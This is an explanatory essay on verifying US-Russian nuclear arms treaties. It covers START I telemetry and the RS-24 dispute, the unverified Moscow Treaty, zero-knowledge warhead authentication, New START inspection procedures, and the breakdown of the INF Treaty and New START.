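Suppose a missile's last stage has a thrust of 100,000 newtons and accelerates at 25 metres per second squared. The total mass, including the payload, is then 4,000 kilograms. If the stage and its remaining fuel account for 3,000 kilograms, the payload is 1,000 kilograms. If analysts wrongly measure the acceleration as 24, they get a payload of 1,167 kilograms. A 4 percent error in acceleration therefore produces a 17 percent error in payload, which helps explain why the protocol prescribed how precise the profile had to be. It also shows why the SALT II argument over the SS-25's throw-weight was hard to settle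 from intercepted signals.

The same method helps to count re-entry vehicles. When the top stage releases one, it becomes lighter, so the same thrust accelerates it a little more. If the stage carries out the steps of a release but its acceleration does not jump, nothing has left the missile. Under the treaty, as under SALT II, such a simulated release still counted as a re-entry vehicle.

The ban had narrow exceptions. Each side could encrypt or encapsulate some data in up to eleven tests a year, and a test that used both methods counted twice. Encapsulation was mostly for the part of re-entry when hot gas around the re-entry vehicle blocks radio signals, so the data can only be recorded. Encryption was allowed only for retired or former types and for two tests a year of one existing type. It could cover only the front section or its parts after they had separated from the rest of the missile.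 These exceptions let each side protect some information about its re-entry vehicles, while the data on throw-weight and releases stayed open.

### The commission and the red box

Disputes went to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which met whenever either side asked. The commission could also change technical details without formally amending the treaty. For example, it extended the deadline for explaining telemetry from 50 to 65 days, according to a version of the protocol from the Federation of American Scientists.

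Much of its work concerned what inspectors could see. A cover that hides the design of one re-entry vehicle might also hide a second. In 2007 the two sides dealt with the covers that Russia used on the SS-25, which was supposed to carry one warhead. A statement published by the US Department of Defense says an assembled cover was 229 centimetres long and up to 134 wide. The United States understood that Russia would add further measurements, visual checks and seals to the inspections. The United States had to reassure Russia too, and in the US Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) it promised to put no more than eight re-entry vehicles on a Trident II while START lasted.

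According to Podvig and Woolf, Russia's old multiple-warhead ICBMs were wearing out in the early 2000s, and the only ICBM in production, the Topol-M, carried one warhead. Russia's only practical way to avoid a steep fall in its number of ICBM warheads was to put several on each Topol-M. START I banned increasing the number of warheads on an existing type of missile. It allowed a new type with more warheads only if the missile differed substantially from the old ones.

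In 2007 Russia tested a Topol-M with multiple warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf say the two missiles were essentially identical. Inspectors would normally have told a new type from an old one by visible differences related to how it worked, but the RS-24 had none. The commission agreed instead that Russia would paint distinctive markings on the RS-24's launcher and attach a removable red box to the front of its canister.

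The United States never formally complained. Podvig and Woolf think both governments knew the RS-24 could be considered a violation, and that it was arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise could not have. They conclude that Washington made a political decision not to pursue the matter, and present the case as a success for flexible treaty rules.

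The red box succeeded in preventing a quarrel, but it solved only the problem of labelling. Inspectors could use it to tell which missile Russia said was in the canister, but it did not make the RS-24 a different missile. The rule against adding warheads failed because the American government did not care enough to enforce it. A government that did care could have used the same facts to accuse Russia of breaking the treaty.

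### The compliance record

Both sides completed their reductions in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but they continued to argue about procedure. The Washington Times (2010) summarised the complaints in the State Department's 2005 compliance report. The Americans had been unable to determine whether Russia exceeded the warhead limits. They also said that Russia had failed to account for road-mobile ICBMs, refused to let inspectors measure missile canisters and failed to provide missile test data. These complaints were not trivial, because they concerned the things that satellites are worst at checking. But the Americans' inability to confirm the number of warheads was not evidence that Russia had too many.

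The next report came out in July 2010, while the Senate was considering New START. It found that Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had kept to the central limits throughout the treaty's 15 years. The Arms Control Association's *State Dept. Report Supports New START; Post's Initial Story Misleading* adds that the US government considered several of the issues it had raised since 2005 to be closed. However, The Washington Times (2010) quoted another sentence from the report, saying that "a number of long-standing compliance issues" were still unresolved when START expired.

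Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American team in the New START talks, said that cheating implies an intent to undermine a treaty and that there was "no history of cheating on the central obligations of START" (Arms Control Association (2010)). She wanted the Senate to approve New START, so she had a reason to present the record favourably. But the administration that complained in 2005 had no such treaty to promote, and it alleged obstruction and missing information rather than a hidden force.

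The State Department reported that the United States was in full compliance with its commitments, but the Russian Foreign Ministry disagreed and published a report on American compliance on 7 August 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (2010). By then neither side could send inspectors to check, because the right to inspect had ended with the treaty on 5 December 2009.

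## The Moscow Treaty and the plans to verify warheads

The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads but set no limit on missiles or launchers, which satellites can see. It had no inspections of its own, and it still had three years to run when START I's inspections ended in December 2009. A more ambitious idea from the 1990s was to check the warheads themselves. American and Russian scientists worked on this for years, but no treaty has used their methods.

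### START II and the outline of START III

START II, signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed warheads and banned MIRVs on ICBMs. Russia would have had to scrap all its SS-18s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia would then have needed more than 800 ICBMs to reach the permitted total, and most analysts thought it could not afford them.

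In March 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin met in Helsinki and outlined a third treaty, START III. It would have lowered the ceiling to between 2,000 and 2,500 warheads by the end of 2007. It would also have made warhead stocks more transparent and required the destruction of warheads, making it harder for either side to increase its arsenal quickly. But formal talks were to begin only once START II was in force.

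START II never entered into force. The US Senate approved it in 1996, but Russia tied its own ratification to the survival of the ABM Treaty and to several related agreements from 1997. The Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* reports that Russia repudiated START II on 14 June 2002, a day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

### Why both governments accepted an unverified treaty

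Presidents Bush and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty three weeks earlier. In hearings in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002), Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Pentagon had worked out how many warheads the United States needed. He said Bush then told Putin that he would go down to that number whatever Russia did, and thought a handshake would be enough.

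Putin wanted a binding treaty with START I's counting rules and compulsory destruction of surplus weapons. He got a binding treaty, but it included neither provision. Russia's old missiles were wearing out, and it could not afford to replace them all, so its force would shrink anyway. The treaty at least committed the United States to reduce its force too, even after Bush left office, and it showed Putin's critics at home that Washington still treated Russia as an equal.

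The United States rejected START I's counting rules because it wanted to be able to put warheads back on its missiles. The rules would also have counted submarines under repair and bombers assigned to conventional missions. Under them, the force the United States planned to keep would have counted as nearly 4,000 warheads. It proposed a detailed definition of an "operationally deployed" warhead, but Russia did not agree, so each side could count in its own way.

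The two governments discussed verification, which Bush called "the most important thing" in March 2002. The Congressional Research Service reports that American negotiators suggested new kinds of inspection that might have let inspectors count the actual warheads on each missile or visit storage sites. Russia wanted a formal system with fixed numbers of inspections, while the United States preferred looser cooperation. They put the question off until after the signing and did not return to it until 2006. Powell nevertheless told senators that the administration "did not seek any new verification measures". He may have been distinguishing verification from "transparency", the word the negotiators used.

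### What START I's inspections could not show

In the meantime, both governments relied on START I's data exchanges and inspections, which had a different purpose. Under START I, an American Trident submarine could count as carrying 192 warheads, eight on each of its 24 missiles. If the US Navy took four warheads off each missile, the submarine would carry 96, and the United States would report 96 under the Moscow Treaty. But START I's inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it, so they might not be able to tell whether it held four or eight.

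The two totals could differ greatly. In July 2009 the American force still counted as 5,916 warheads under START I, more than twice the Moscow Treaty's upper limit. This figure included warheads attributed to empty silos and to four submarines that the Navy had converted to carry cruise missiles.

In December 2004 the Knight Ridder news service reported on a joint assessment by 15 American intelligence agencies. According to Arms Control Wonk's *IC Can't Verify Moscow Treaty* (2004), the agencies could not verify Russian compliance with high certainty without START I's procedures. They thought Russia could in some circumstances deploy a few hundred warheads above the limit of 2,200 unnoticed, but they also expected a lack of money to force Russia down to about 1,500.

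An extra 300 warheads would exceed the limit by about 14 percent. Jeffrey Lewis, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk article, thought a few hundred more would not change the strategic balance. If he was right, the treaty might have passed the 1970s test of "adequate" verification. But the reassuring forecast of 1,500 warheads depended on Russia's budget, which could have recovered before 2012.

### The argument in the Senate

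Powell conceded that the treaty was "not constructed to be verifiable". He argued that it didn't need to be, because the United States would have made the same cuts without it. If Russia had chosen to stay at 6,000 warheads, he said, Bush would have accepted that. Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican, added that negotiating a treaty in the Cold War style would have taken years. He put more faith in the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to dismantle Russian weapons.

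In testimony published by the Los Alamos Study Group, Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, doubted that the treaty legally obliged either side to do anything. His doubt was reasonable, because the treaty set no schedule and its limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day it expired. Until then, either side could stop its cuts or reverse them.

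Powell answered that earlier treaties had not required the destruction of warheads either. Joseph Biden, who chaired the committee, replied that they had required the destruction of launchers, which left spare warheads with nothing to carry them. Under the Moscow Treaty a country could store the warhead, keep the missile and later put them back together. Biden had the stronger argument about breakout. Powell responded that neither country had any reason to pay for weapons it did not need, which was plausible in 2002 but gave no protection if relations got worse.

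Lugar also asked about the three years between the end of START I and the end of the Moscow Treaty. Powell said the governments had about seven years to find an answer. They did not find one in time, and for 14 months neither side could inspect the other's missiles. The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to 0, according to a statement from Lugar's office reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Both sides made their cuts smoothly, but they had planned to make them anyway, so their success is little evidence of how well an unverified treaty would hold if one side wanted to cheat.

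### A warhead's radiation gives away too much

Destroying warheads under a START III would have raised a new problem. A country could dismantle a mock-up in front of inspectors and hide the real weapon, as *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explains. Inspectors therefore need to know that the object is a real warhead, usually without seeing inside its container.

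Radiation is the obvious thing to measure, and inspectors measured it with neutron detectors under the INF Treaty. The plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a warhead also emits gamma rays. Each isotope, or variant of an element, emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a good detector can recognise weapons plutonium from a few metres away.

But the same measurement also reveals details of the warhead's design. The relative strength of the gamma rays shows the exact mix of isotopes, and the neutrons help to show how much plutonium there is. Other parts of the weapon absorb some of the radiation, which gives clues about their material and thickness. A rival could use this information to learn how the designers made the warhead small. Nuclear powers also could not simply show the data to international inspectors, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other countries acquire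 nuclear weapons.

Scientists have developed two main ways of using radiation to check a warhead. The first, attribute measurement, checks a few general properties, such as whether an object contains more than a certain amount of plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues point out that a narrow range of acceptable values may reveal secrets, while a wide one makes the system easier to fool. For example, a plain lump of plutonium might pass as a warhead.

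In template matching, inspectors compare the object with a warhead they trust is real. They might get this reference by choosing a deployed missile at random and having its warhead removed, since a country is unlikely to put fakes on the missiles it relies on. A lump of plutonium would not match the reference. But the reference measurements are secret, and if the reference is a fake, matching fakes will pass.

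### The Trilateral Initiative and the problem of trusting the box

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, worked on a practical system called the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries would submit surplus weapons material for permanent monitoring while its shape and composition were still secret. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered checking that each object was a real warhead or warhead component but settled for checking the material, partly because templates were difficult to authenticate.

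They also had to decide how much cheating mattered, and used 1 percent of the monitored stock as a working figure. If 10 of the 1,000 containers in a store were fakes, inspectors would have to measure 258 containers, chosen at random, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), the system had to determine whether each container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum. The parties defined weapons-grade plutonium as having at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. The scientists used gamma rays to make the first two checks. For the third, they combined gamma-ray data with a count of neutrons arriving close together, because a plutonium nucleus releases several at once when it splits.

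An information barrier kept the measurements from the inspectors. The prototype was a large box that showed a green light for yes and a red light for no, and it shut down if anyone opened it.

Both sides then had to trust the box. The host might fear that hidden electronics were recording the secret data, and the inspectors might fear that a hidden switch turned the light green for fakes. Mayhew explains that if the IAEA supplied the box, American or Russian security officials would examine it by methods they would not disclose. The IAEA would then have to confirm that they had not altered it. If the officials rejected the box, they might not explain why or even give it back.

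Inspectors could test the box with unclassified plutonium, but a hidden switch could stay off during the test. The three parties therefore agreed to design, build and test the equipment together and to keep checking it. They were still working out how to do this when the Bush and Putin administrations ended the project in 2002. American and Russian laboratories continued on their own and by 2010 had demonstrated the prototype to the satisfaction of Russian security officials.

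The project's joint working group concluded in 2002 that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. That conclusion seems too optimistic, since the parties had not settled how the IAEA would authenticate the equipment and had a method only for plutonium, not uranium. But Shea and Mayhew both blame the project's failure mainly on a loss of political support, and later laboratory work suggests that scientists could have made more progress if their governments had wanted it.

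### A zero-knowledge check, step by step

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without recording the secret data. They borrowed from cryptography the zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues set out the steps in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

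The host shines a beam of neutrons through a warhead onto a row of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a pattern like an X-ray picture, which is secret. Before the inspectors arrive, the host exposes the detectors to just enough neutrons to cancel out the expected pattern. The table gives an example with three detectors and invented numbers, in which every detector should end at 1,000.

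| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing through a real warhead (secret) | 300 | 700 | 500 |
| Loaded beforehand (secret) | 700 | 300 | 500 |
| **Final count, real warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Passing through a fake (secret) | 400 | 600 | 500 |
| **Final count, fake** | **1,100** | **900** | **1,000** |

The inspectors see only the final counts. If the warhead is real, every count is 1,000, the number they knew to expect, so they learn nothing about its design.

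A dishonest host could load a set of detectors with 600, 400 and 500 to suit the fake. The host therefore has to bring two loaded sets, and the inspectors decide at random which one goes behind the trusted reference warhead and which behind the object they are checking. If the host has doctored one set, there is a 50 percent chance that it ends up behind the reference, and then both objects give wrong counts. If the host has doctored both, the reference always gives wrong counts. Over ten rounds with newly loaded detectors, the host's chance of escaping detection falls to one in 1,024.

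Cheating also puts the host's own secrets at risk, because the uneven counts reveal something about how the real warhead differs from the fake.

The host also has to hide the random variation in the counts. When 300 neutrons get through on average, the number typically varies by about 17 (the square root of 300), and for 700 it varies by about 26. If the host loaded exactly 700 and 300 each time, inspectors who repeated the test often enough could work out the secret pattern from how much the counts varied. The host must therefore vary the loaded amounts randomly, so that every final count varies by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), whatever is inside the warhead.

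In practice inspectors might check several objects at once. Philippe and colleagues consider one reference and nine fakes, with one honest set of detectors and nine doctored ones. The honest set has a one in ten chance of ending up behind the reference. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which they assume the test misses 10 percent of the time. The host's chance of success is then

1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 0.19

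or 19 percent in one round. In two independent rounds it would be under 4 percent.

### What the experiments have shown

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea with aluminium and steel cubes under a hood. Their seven detectors contained tiny droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons struck them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. They compared the reference arrangement with an identical one and four altered ones. The method confirmed the match and could pick out objects that differed significantly. But they viewed the cubes from only one direction, and a real warhead is far more complicated.

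Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) used actual uranium in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector. By counting only the neutrons that arrived in two short time windows, the team could tell highly enriched uranium from the depleted uranium they used as a fake. They disguised the counts further by placing a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The same foil stayed in place for both objects, so inspectors could still compare them.

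Their device is also easier to trust. Modern chips contain millions of parts too small for inspectors to check by X-ray, so other researchers have proposed using 1980s computers. Kowitt and colleagues used no digital processor. They built the circuit from about 500 ordinary components, each roughly a centimetre in size, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal. Inspectors could X-ray the components or take some apart. Someone could still swap a component during manufacture or shipping, and the team has not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the neutron source.

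Other researchers propose tracking warheads instead of measuring them. Each country would declare its warheads, and sensors and seals would show whether any left the declared sites. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents software that would let a country prove that its records fit a treaty's limits without revealing sensitive details. Military officials may find tracking easier to accept, but it cannot show that an object declared as a warhead really is one.

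According to Mayhew and colleagues, no treaty has yet used any of the radiation systems for identifying warheads. They consider zero-knowledge methods promising but warn that these are complex and unfamiliar to negotiators. A United Nations group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament is due to start work in 2027.

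## New START: fewer inspections and direct warhead counts

New START's inspectors counted the covered re-entry vehicles on a missile and accepted the host's word that each was a weapon, without using any of these methods for identifying warheads. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010, four months after START I's inspections had ended. The US Senate approved it that December by 71 to 26, and it took effect on 5 February 2011.

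### Three limits

Both sides had seven years to get down to three limits. The table follows the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

| Limit | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1,550 warheads | Every re-entry vehicle on a deployed missile, nuclear or conventional, plus one warhead for each deployed bomber | Warheads in storage; decoys and ballast on a nuclear missile |
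| 700 deployed delivery vehicles | ICBMs and SLBMs in their launchers; nuclear-capable heavy bombers in service | Missiles in storage; bombers under repair |
| 800 launchers and bombers in all | ICBM and SLBM launchers, full or empty; nuclear-capable heavy bombers, in service or not | Launchers and bombers that their owner has converted so that they cannot use nuclear weapons |

Under New START, a submarine carrying 20 missiles with four warheads each would add 20 to the count of deployed delivery vehicles, 80 to the count of warheads and 20 to the count of launchers. If it unloaded its missiles and went into a shipyard, only the 20 launchers would still count. START I would have kept counting it as fully armed.

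Obama and Medvedev at first agreed to limit only delivery vehicles and warheads. The negotiators added the third limit, on launchers, to make it harder for a country to exceed the other two quickly. Without it, a country could have kept hundreds of empty silos and submarine tubes ready to load with stored missiles.

New START counted each bomber as one warhead instead of counting the weapons on board. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so an actual count would have come to zero, even though crews could load weapons from nearby stores. The United States justified the rule by arguing that bombers are too slow for a first strike and therefore make a crisis less dangerous. That argument is fair, but the rule means that the limit of 1,550 warheads understates what each side could use. If a bomber can carry 20 cruise missiles, 40 such bombers count as 40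 warheads but could carry 800.

### From attributed warheads to actual ones

New START counted the re-entry vehicles each missile actually carried, rather than attributing a number to each missile type. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that this ended START I's overcounting of deployed warheads. Two missiles of the same type at the same base could carry different numbers of re-entry vehicles, which suited the American military.

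*New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) calls New START the first treaty with provisions for directly counting the warheads on a missile. START I inspectors also looked at re-entry vehicles, but only to check that a missile carried no more than the number attributed to it.

Counting the warheads actually on missiles made the treaty fairer but also more dependent on inspectors, because flight tests show only how many warheads a type of missile can carry. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that both sides could probably count missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence using NTM, but would become less confident about warheads without inspections and notifications.

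New START also required unique identifiers on every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber, whereas START I had required them only on missiles for mobile launchers. Each country chose how to mark its own weapons but could not change an identifier after declaring it. If a missile was in a canister, the country had to copy the identifier onto the outside. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers.

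### Eighteen inspections instead of 28

START I had nine types of inspection and three types of exhibition. New START kept exhibitions but had only two types of inspection:

- Type One inspections, up to ten a year, covered bases for ICBMs, missile submarines and heavy bombers.
- Type Two inspections, up to eight a year, covered places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges, and also checked that the owner had converted or destroyed weapons as it said.

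The two presidents had asked for a simpler and cheaper system. Rose Gottemoeller wrote in her September 2010 article *New START* that military commanders also wanted fewer interruptions to their work. Type One inspections therefore combined two START I visits, one to check the declared numbers and one to count re-entry vehicles.

She also argued that there was less to inspect. The Soviet Union had declared 70 sites under START I, some of them in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, while Russia declared 35 under New START. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Admiral Mike Mullen, the top American military officer, said there would be almost twice as many inspections per site each year as before.

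Mullen's comparison shows a doubling only if each Type One inspection counts as two. New START's 18 visits to 35 sites come to 0.51 per site, about 29 percent more than the 0.40 under START I, which allowed 28 visits to 70 sites. Counting the ten Type One inspections twice gives 28 visits, or 0.80 per site, which is double the START I rate. But Russia had closed many of the 70 sites long before START I expired, so in the treaty's last years its quota also allowed more visits per site than Mullen's comparison suggests. New START probably gave the Americans about as much inspection as they had in 2009.

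### Factory gates and flight tests

The treaty ended portal monitoring at Votkinsk, as Russia had insisted. Instead, each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left a factory, so that the other side could look for it by satellite. After that, the other side could use the missile's identifier to follow it through the notifications.

This was a weaker check, because inspectors at the gate could have noticed a missile that Russia had not announced, while a satellite would have had to be overhead at the right moment. But counting new missiles also mattered less than before. The monitors had helped to check START I's cap on spare mobile missiles. New START had no such cap, though it did limit the launchers needed to fire them.

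Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, objects to this. He describes the treaty as a deliberate trade in which Obama's negotiators gave up portal monitoring, the ban on encrypting telemetry and several of START I's limits. In return, he says, they got small savings, convenience for the military and freedom to decide how many warheads to put on each missile. Smith has a point about the limits, since a large stock of spare mobile missiles would be useful in a long war. But once the two sides had decided not to limit spares, portal monitors would have been counting missiles the treaty allowed.

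New START also reduced the exchange of telemetry. The two sides had shared data on every flight test, but now shared it on an equal number of launches, up to five a year each, and the side that conducted the tests chose which ones. Gottemoeller replied to critics that telemetry was no longer needed for verification. The treaty did not attribute warheads to types of missile, so nobody had to use flight tests to work out how many warheads to count for a new missile. She called the exchange a transparency measure.

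She was right that the data were not a check on any of the three limits. But telemetry helps analysts estimate how many warheads a missile could carry, and so how many its owner could add in a breakout. A country that can choose which five tests to share data from can leave out the most informative ones.

### One visit to a missile base

Suppose American inspectors want to visit a Russian base with ICBMs in silos. The table shows the deadlines up to when they choose a missile.

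| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 32 hours before landing | The United States announces that a team is coming but does not name the base |
| Landing | Russian escorts meet up to ten inspectors at one of two agreed airports and examine their equipment |
| Within 4 hours of landing | The team leader names the base in writing |
| Within 1 more hour | The base stops all movements that could hide something |
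| Within 24 hours of the leader naming the base | The escorts get the team to the base |
| Within 1 hour of arrival | The hosts give a safety briefing and a written declaration; the team leader then chooses a missile |

During the freeze, the Russians may not take missiles, mobile launchers or large closed vehicles out of the base. They also may not open silo doors or start work on re-entry vehicles. The INF Treaty had given hosts only nine hours to deliver inspectors, and New START's longer deadline allowed for bad weather and unreliable transport. Until the inspectors arrive, the Americans have to rely on satellites to see whether the Russians are keeping to the freeze.

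The escorts also had to say how many of the base's missiles were there. If fewer than half were present, the team could pick another base or go home without using up one of its inspections. This mattered mostly at bases for mobile missiles, because the treaty set no limits on where deployed mobile launchers could go.

The written declaration gives the number of re-entry vehicles on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors choose a missile only after receiving it, so the hosts have to declare a number for every missile before they know which one the team will check. The team leader can also pick one silo to check that the hosts say is empty.

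At the chosen silo, the inspectors check its position against the declared coordinates with a satellite navigation receiver that the Russians supply. They then watch from no more than 50 metres away while the Russians open the silo door. They may look inside any vehicle used in the work, in case it holds spare re-entry vehicles or a second front section.

The Russians can show the front section in the silo or take it to a building. If they take it away, each inspector in a small group may look into the silo for up to three minutes to confirm that the whole front section has come off. The inspectors follow it to the building, check that the building contains nothing else, and watch or seal the exits. The Russians then remove the nose cone out of sight and put covers over the re-entry vehicles. The inspectors see the covers beforehand and can measure the hard ones, because an oversized cover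 could hide two re-entry vehicles.

Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from no more than five metres away. If the Russians declared four re-entry vehicles, the inspectors should see four covered cones. Afterwards they look around the building again to check that nobody has removed a re-entry vehicle and left it there.

The treaty sets no deadline for this part. The team has up to 24 hours for the rest of the visit, when it checks the empty silo, counts the missiles at the base's maintenance facility and reads their identifiers. The team leader and an escort then sign two copies of a report, each in English and Russian. The inspectors can write down anything they found ambiguous, and the Russians can add an explanation. The team returns to the airport and has 24 hours to leave the country.

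Edward Warner, a Pentagon negotiator, told senators that inspections would deter cheating because each side knew the other had a good chance of finding discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. As under START I, that chance depends on the scale of the cheating. If one missile in ten secretly carried extra warheads, inspectors who checked eight missiles a year at random would have about a 57 percent chance of picking at least one of them within a year and about a 92 percent chance within three years.

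### What the radiation detector could establish

A missile's front section could also carry decoys or ballast, which did not count as warheads. The inspectors could ask the hosts to show that such an object was not nuclear, and the hosts could choose to do this with a neutron detector.

The team first measures the natural background at least 50 metres from any missile and uses it to calculate a threshold. It then places the detector between seven centimetres and two metres from the object and takes two readings. If their average is no higher than the threshold, the object passes as non-nuclear. A higher average goes into the report. For example, using invented numbers, if the background is 400 counts and the threshold is 480, a decoy averaging 410 would pass, but an object averaging 900 would not.

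Inspectors did not use the detector to confirm that a declared warhead was real. They had little need to, since a country that declared a dummy on a missile as a warhead would only use up its own allowance under the limit. The detector also could not reveal much about a weapon's design, because inspectors pointed it at objects that were supposed to contain no nuclear material.

Inspectors could also use it on bombers, choosing up to three at an air base. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bomber Inspections “More Intrusive” under New START* quotes Gottemoeller as saying that checks inside the bomb bays went further in some ways than those under START I.

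### The database and the commission

As under START I, inspectors checked declarations that both sides updated every six months and corrected in between by notification. If a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, for example, both the missile and the silo became non-deployed, and that side had to notify the other within five days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* describes these data as showing details of each side's forces and operations that NTM alone could not.

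At exhibitions, each side had to show the other any new type of missile or bomber, and the first launcher or bomber it converted by each method. Russia had to exhibit the RS-24, the missile with the red box, before regular inspections began.

Disputes went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which the negotiators modelled closely on START I's commission. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, it met at least twice a year, in private. It could not impose a decision on either government.

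Both sides met the three limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). They also used their inspection rights heavily. By October 2012, about eight months into the treaty's second year, the United States had carried out 14 of its 18 inspections for that year and Russia 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. In March 2020 the two governments agreed to suspend inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The quotas had allowed each side 162 inspections over the nine full treaty years before the suspension.

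### Fewer warheads, but stores full of them

Critics in Washington thought the system was too weak from the start. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) argued that verification had to become more reliable as the number of warheads fell. This principle is sound, because 100 hidden warheads would have been less than 2 percent of START I's limit of 6,000 but more than 6 percent of New START's limit. It is less clear that the treaty fell short of this standard, since its inspectors could check a declaration of the actual number of warheads, which START I's inspectors could not do.

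Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy, called the verification regime "very weak" in 2020. A summary of Gottemoeller's reply in CISAC's *The New START verification regime* calls this odd, because other administration officials had repeatedly acknowledged that the treaty made the United States safer.

New START's biggest gap was that, like the earlier treaties, it did not limit stored warheads. A country could keep to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads and still have thousands more in storage. Podvig wrote in July 2010 that the United States had 5,113 weapons in its active arsenal, of which only 1,968 were deployed strategic warheads. Estimates that included weapons awaiting dismantlement ran as high as 9,600 for the United States and 12,000 for Russia.

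Gottemoeller did not claim that the treaty solved this. She said the United States wanted to include stored and shorter-range weapons in the next talks, and that Russia would be reluctant to discuss them if the Senate rejected New START. Her argument was reasonable in 2010, but the two countries never signed a follow-on treaty. Putin turned down an American proposal for further cuts in 2013, and talks in 2020 ended without agreement.

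### The converted American launchers

Russia's main complaint was about launchers and bombers that the United States had removed from the count. In February 2018, Moscow announced that it had completed its own reductions but could not confirm some of the American ones. It objected to the conversion of 56 Trident launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers, and to the exclusion of four silos that the Americans used for training. The Day's *Russia accuses U.S. of violating nuclear pact ahead of summit* reports the Russian foreign ministry's claim that counting these would put the United States 101 over the limit of 800.

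The 56 tubes were on 14 submarines, four on each. According to Pavel Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), the Americans removed the gas generators that push the missile out of the tube and bolted the covers shut. Russia objected that the Americans could put the generators back. The United States answered that the treaty did not require conversion to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking that the tubes were unusable.

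Each side could find support in the treaty's wording. A converted launcher had to be incapable of firing a missile, and the other side had to be able to "confirm the results". But the treaty let the owner choose among several procedures or develop a new one. If the other side questioned a new procedure, the owner had to discuss and demonstrate it in the commission but did not have to wait for approval.

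Podvig first thought that Russia was probably right and suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. Two days later, after a reader pointed him to the list of permitted procedures, he decided that the Russian case was weaker than he had thought, though it still had some merit. He said the rules were so loose partly because Russia had complained about the cost of converting and destroying weapons under START I, and the negotiators had wanted something simple and cheap.

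He mostly sided with the Americans on the four training silos, because the silos could not launch a missile and the treaty counted only "full-scale" training launchers. But START I had counted the same silos, so he thought the Americans should show the Russians what was different. This would have been easy, since one of the bases had once offered the public a tour of its training silo.

The Carnegie Endowment also thinks the United States chose its conversion methods in good faith. The military stakes were modest because, as Podvig pointed out, the United States could add many warheads to its existing missiles with or without the 56 tubes. The dispute was more serious politically, because a Russian official said in 2018 that Moscow would discuss extending the treaty only once Washington returned to full compliance. In 2017 the two governments had considered a joint statement setting out their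 disagreement, but they never issued it. They extended the treaty anyway in February 2021, and The New Daily (2021) reported in May 2021 that Russia was still making the same complaint.

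## How the INF Treaty and New START broke down

In January 1961, while governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article in Foreign Affairs entitled "After Detection—What?" He thought governments were neglecting what they would do once they had caught a violator. The same problem arose at the end of both the INF Treaty and New START. American intelligence detected a Russian missile that it judged illegal under the INF Treaty. Russia openly announced that it was suspending New START, so there was little to detect. The United States did not find a response that brought Russia back into compliance with either treaty.

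### Why detection alone does not deter

Iklé argued that even very good inspectors will not deter a government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. The injured country might also avoid protesting a violation it could no longer prevent, so as not to disrupt its larger plans. He saw some use for economic and political sanctions, but doubted they would work without military measures.

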